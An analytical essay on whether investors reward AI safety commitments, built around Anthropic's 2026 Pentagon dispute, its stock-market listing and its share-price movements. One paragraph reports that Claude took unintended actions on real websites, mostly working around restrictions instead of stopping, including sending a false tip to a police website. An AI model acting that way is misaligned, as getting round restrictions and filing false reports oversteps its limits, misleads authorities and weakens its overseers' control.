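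Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, when its publicly traded parent, Alphabet, was worth about $2.2 trillion. If the framework had convinced investors that Alphabet was worth $50 billion more, the shares would have risen by about 2.3%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary daily gain. Google had also presented a long list of new AI products at its developer conference three days earlier, so even a larger rise would have been hard to attribute to the framework.

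Companies choose when to announce good news, which makes the problem worse. Character.AI announced new protections for minors at about the time of the first lawsuit. If a listed company did the same, its shares might fall on the day it announced a real safety improvement, and an event study would then make the improvement look harmful.

The closest evidence that investors reward attention to AI risk comes from annual reports. In *Does AI bring value to firms?*, Wang and Yen found that the AI risk factors companies disclose help explain their share prices, and concluded that investors value a company's awareness of AI risk. But Cao, Liu, Qiu and Zhao found that companies with such warnings had a higher risk of extreme losses, judging by their share and option prices. This was especially true of companies that warned about regulation, competition or ethics, according to Mirova's *Information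 in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure*.

Both findings could be true. A company that uses AI heavily may have better prospects and more ways to fail, and its lawyers will write more about AI risk. Investors might then pay a high price for the prospects, which would look like a response to the warnings. Much of what companies write about AI is also voluntary, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), so the companies that disclose a lot may differ from the others in many ways.

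An audit can lead companies to improve even if share prices never react. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The providers may have been embarrassed or worried about their reputation with customers.

Six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, which could make a better test possible. If the auditors publish their findings on different days, away from product launches and financial results, researchers could compare the reactions to good and bad reports. Six reports would still be a very small sample, and any company without listed shares would add nothing to it. With daily noise of 3%, researchers could not distinguish an average reaction of less than about 2.4% from chance. They might therefore fail to detect a reaction even if investors added $30 billion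 to the value of a $1.3 trillion company after every clean audit.

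## Anthropic from the Pentagon dispute to its stock-market listing

Six audit reports may be too few to show whether investors reward safety work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is only one case, but it put far more money at stake. In February 2026 the US government threatened the company's business over two safety commitments, and Anthropic refused to drop them. Investors had priced the company two weeks earlier, and they priced it again in May and November.

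### The refusal and what it put at risk

Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round on February 12, at a valuation of $380 billion. It was already arguing with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan reports that the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence contractors' work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

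The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue. The designation put more revenue at risk, because many of the large businesses that buy Anthropic's models also work for the Pentagon. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. He had a reason to stress the damage, since Anthropic was asking the court to block those actions. But if he was right, the stand was expensive, because a lasting loss of $3 billion a year would reduce Anthropic's value by about $81 billion at February's multiple of 27 times revenue.

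Reuters reported in early March that several investors were pressing Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that some had approached their own contacts in the Trump administration. This is the clearest sign that investors saw Anthropic's stand as a risk to their money. It is weaker evidence that they wanted Anthropic to give in, since an investor can support the limits and still want a quieter argument.

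### June to October

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. At a run-rate of $47 billion, the company earned about $2.4 billion in 19 days, so losing even half of that would have equaled about 0.1% of its $965 billion valuation. The risk that the government could force another withdrawal was a bigger worry for investors.

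It is unclear how much of this risk came from the February refusal. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An investor might reasonably have concluded that any leading developer could lose a product for a few weeks, whatever it had said about weapons.

In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning should interest investors in any AI company that promises to restrict dangerous uses,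 because keeping such a promise requires some influence over the models. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

On October 9, less than three weeks before it published its prospectus, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for instance, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

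A cautious investor could take the October report as a sign that Anthropic doesn't hide its failures, since it published embarrassing details just before asking the public for money. The investor could also suspect that Anthropic's lawyers wanted the news out before the sale, because buyers can sue over missing information. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), detecting and reporting the false tip took two months, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". An investor who relies on Anthropic to monitor its own models should probably care more about the delay than about the tip.

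Anthropic was still private during all of these events, so no share price showed how investors reacted to them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic fell by about 4% in prediction markets after news that its third-quarter revenue had grown "only" 45% in three months. There seems to be no similar figure for the June withdrawal, the rulings or the October report.

### The offering at $83

On November 18 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, up from the 825 million shares at $70 to $78 it had planned, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a public offering. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that the total rose to $93.5 billion after the underwriters bought their extra shares.

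Anthropic's shares were priced $5 above the top of the range because the banks had underestimated demand, but the high price doesn't show that investors approved of the company's stand. Investors already knew about the ban, both rulings and the October incidents when Anthropic set the range, so it should already have included any discount or premium for those events. The banks could have underestimated demand for any number of reasons.

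News reports soon disagreed about the company's value. Oreskovic put it at $1.5 trillion at the offering price. The next day the shares closed up 17% at $97.17, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower figure.

Both figures are right, but they count different shares. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18 billion shares, the fully diluted count, which includes shares that don't exist yet but probably will, such as those employees can claim under their pay packages. Dividing $1.3 trillion by $97.17 gives about 13 billion, roughly the number that already exist. On the first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed only 7.58 billion shares beside a market value that implied 13 billion. That lower count may cover only some of Anthropic's share classes.

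Valuations in private rounds usually count all potential shares, so $1.5 trillion is the figure to compare with May's $965 billion. Anthropic's fully diluted value at that day's close was about 82% higher than in May, whereas comparing the $1.3 trillion figure with May's valuation would show a gain of 35%.

### Two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, above their $83 offering price, but lost much of that gain within half an hour. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). On November 24, Anthropic's shares fell below the offering price, touching $75.61 before closing at $81.91, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

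The shares then gained 10.98% on November 27, compared with 2.31% for the Nasdaq Composite (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). On November 30 they gained another 15.86%, compared with 1.45% for the index (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). By December 3 they had risen for six sessions in a row and closed at $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

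Buying by index funds probably caused part of the rise. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading on November 30, the day of the largest gain. Investors also expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100, which the exchange confirmed on the evening of December 3. JPMorgan estimated that joining would lead to $12.7 billion of share purchases, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

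### How much of the rise revenue explains

The table uses the fully diluted value at each date. For November and December, revenue is the third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion times four.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February round | Private | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| May round | Private | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
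| November 18, offering | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $67.2 billion | 22.3 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | $67.2 billion | 26.1 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion | $67.2 billion | 22.0 |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | $2.19 trillion | $67.2 billion | 32.6 |

Some analysts quote much higher multiples because they use past sales. At about $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). Most of those months came before its revenue began to grow rapidly.

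Between February and the November offering, Anthropic's value almost quadrupled while its revenue grew 4.8 times. If investors had still paid 27.1 times revenue, as they did in February, the company would have been worth about $1.82 trillion. It sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about $320 billion less, so revenue growth more than accounts for the rise in value.

Starting from May gives the opposite result. At May's multiple of 20.5, revenue of $67.2 billion would have made Anthropic worth $1.38 trillion, which is $120 billion less than its valuation in the offering. A critic of the Pentagon stand could therefore claim that investors punished Anthropic by $320 billion, and a supporter that they rewarded it by $120 billion.

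Neither claim is convincing. Investors were right to expect fast growth in February, since the $380 billion valuation was only about 8 times the revenue Anthropic had by late May. One would expect a lower multiple in November for a larger company whose growth had slowed, even if investors had never heard of the Pentagon dispute.

The $120 billion gain since May is just as uncertain, because May's revenue figure was a run-rate, which reflects the latest sales, while November's averages a whole quarter. If revenue was still growing by 45% a quarter in September, the run-rate that month was about $76 billion, the multiple at the offering was just under 20, and the gain becomes a shortfall of about $50 billion. Growth may have slowed during the quarter, in which case the true figure is between the two.

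A safety premium could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. Taking 5% off Anthropic's value at the offering, roughly the premium for carefulness in the earlier example, would lower its multiple from 22.3 to 21.2. Choosing a different month's revenue changes the multiple by more than that. The market price was even less steady, with Anthropic gaining about $700 billion in value between November 24 and December 3 without publishing new revenue figures.

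### What buyers said they were paying for

The public explanations for Anthropic's share price are mostly about money. Reuters wrote that investors were still working out how to value the company and had to judge its revenue growth, profitability and ability to turn heavy spending on AI into lasting returns (*Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride*, carried by The Queenslander, 2026). An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) attributed the volatility to "wildly different opinions" about future profits.

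Analysts also explained the fall below $83 without mentioning safety. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management said the offering was probably overpriced, "like most IPOs". Fiona Cincotta of StoneX worried that slower data-centre construction could hold back Anthropic's development. Dina reports that the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush were nevertheless positive about the shares and set price targets of up to $150. ABC Bourse adds that the founders had put some investors off. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

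Anthropic raised safety in its video for investors, but little is public about what large investors asked in private meetings before the offering. Some may have pressed the company on the October incidents or on the limits it sets for military customers. Journalists usually ask analysts why a price moved that day, and a long-standing safety commitment is rarely the reason, so the lack of safety comments in analysts' quotes is only weak evidence that buyers didn't care about it.

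Investors' fear of bad financial news is clearer in the rest of the market. On December 4, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by more than 3.8% amid financial worries unrelated to the safety of AI models. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target. Nvidia was also expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

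### Did the stand help, hurt or make no difference?

The first evidence that the stand may have helped Anthropic comes from its customers. The Claude app reached the top of Apple's American download chart just after the ban. Anthropic's revenue growth also sped up, from about 22% a month between January 2025 and February 2026 to about 41% a month between February and late May.

But Anthropic earns much less from individual subscribers than from businesses, which were buying its models largely for coding. Growth then slowed to about 13% a month in the third quarter, while the company's position on weapons and surveillance stayed the same. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models becoming less competitive with those of its rivals. If that is right, model quality probably also explains much of the earlier, faster growth.

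The stand may also have helped Anthropic hire and keep researchers. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a public letter supporting Anthropic's limits. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people joined or stayed because of the dispute.

The stand may instead have cost Anthropic a lot of business, with growth hiding the loss. Between February and May the company added $33 billion to its run-rate revenue, an average of more than $300 million a day. The whole Pentagon contract was worth less than one day of that growth. Even if cautious customers had kept $3 billion a year away from Anthropic, nobody outside the company could have seen it in the revenue figures, because customers who quietly choose another supplier don't announce it. Without that loss, Anthropic's run-rate in May would have been $50 billion,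 and at the same multiple the company would have been worth about $62 billion more.

Alternatively, investors may have paid little attention to the dispute. GIC and Coatue still wanted more shares in May, after the president had banned the company's products, at two and a half times the February price. They might have studied the dispute and judged the damage small, or been too interested in the company's growth to worry about it, and the price would be the same in both cases.

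The prices make it unlikely that investors punished Anthropic severely and lastingly for the dispute. If they had considered the company badly damaged in March, it would have struggled to raise $65 billion in May. The dispute could still have raised or lowered its valuation by several per cent, which for a company this size means tens of billions of dollars. My best guess is that Anthropic lost a modest amount of business and investors accepted this because the company was growing so fast, but there is little evidence to favour this explanation over the others.

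### The Anthropic that said yes

The effect of refusing the Pentagon's terms on Anthropic's price can't be measured, because there is no otherwise identical company that accepted them. Everything else that happened in those ten months, from new models to rising interest rates, also affected the price.

OpenAI is the closest comparison, since it signed with the Pentagon when Anthropic would not. Its annualised revenue had levelled off at about $50 billion in the autumn, while Anthropic's was higher and still growing in the third quarter. Crediting Anthropic's lead to its stand on weapons would be a mistake, because the two companies sell different products to different customers, and Xinhua links OpenAI's disappointing sales to a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2.

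Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, the dispute could provide a somewhat better test. If the full appeals court overturned the designation, or refused to hear the case, investors would learn the news on a date that Anthropic had not chosen. An event study could then estimate how much they thought the designation was costing the company, but only a very large effect would be detectable soon. If Anthropic's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 7%, which is plausible after its first ten days of trading, a single ruling would need to move the shares by about 14%, or about $300 billion at the December 3 price, to stand out from chance.
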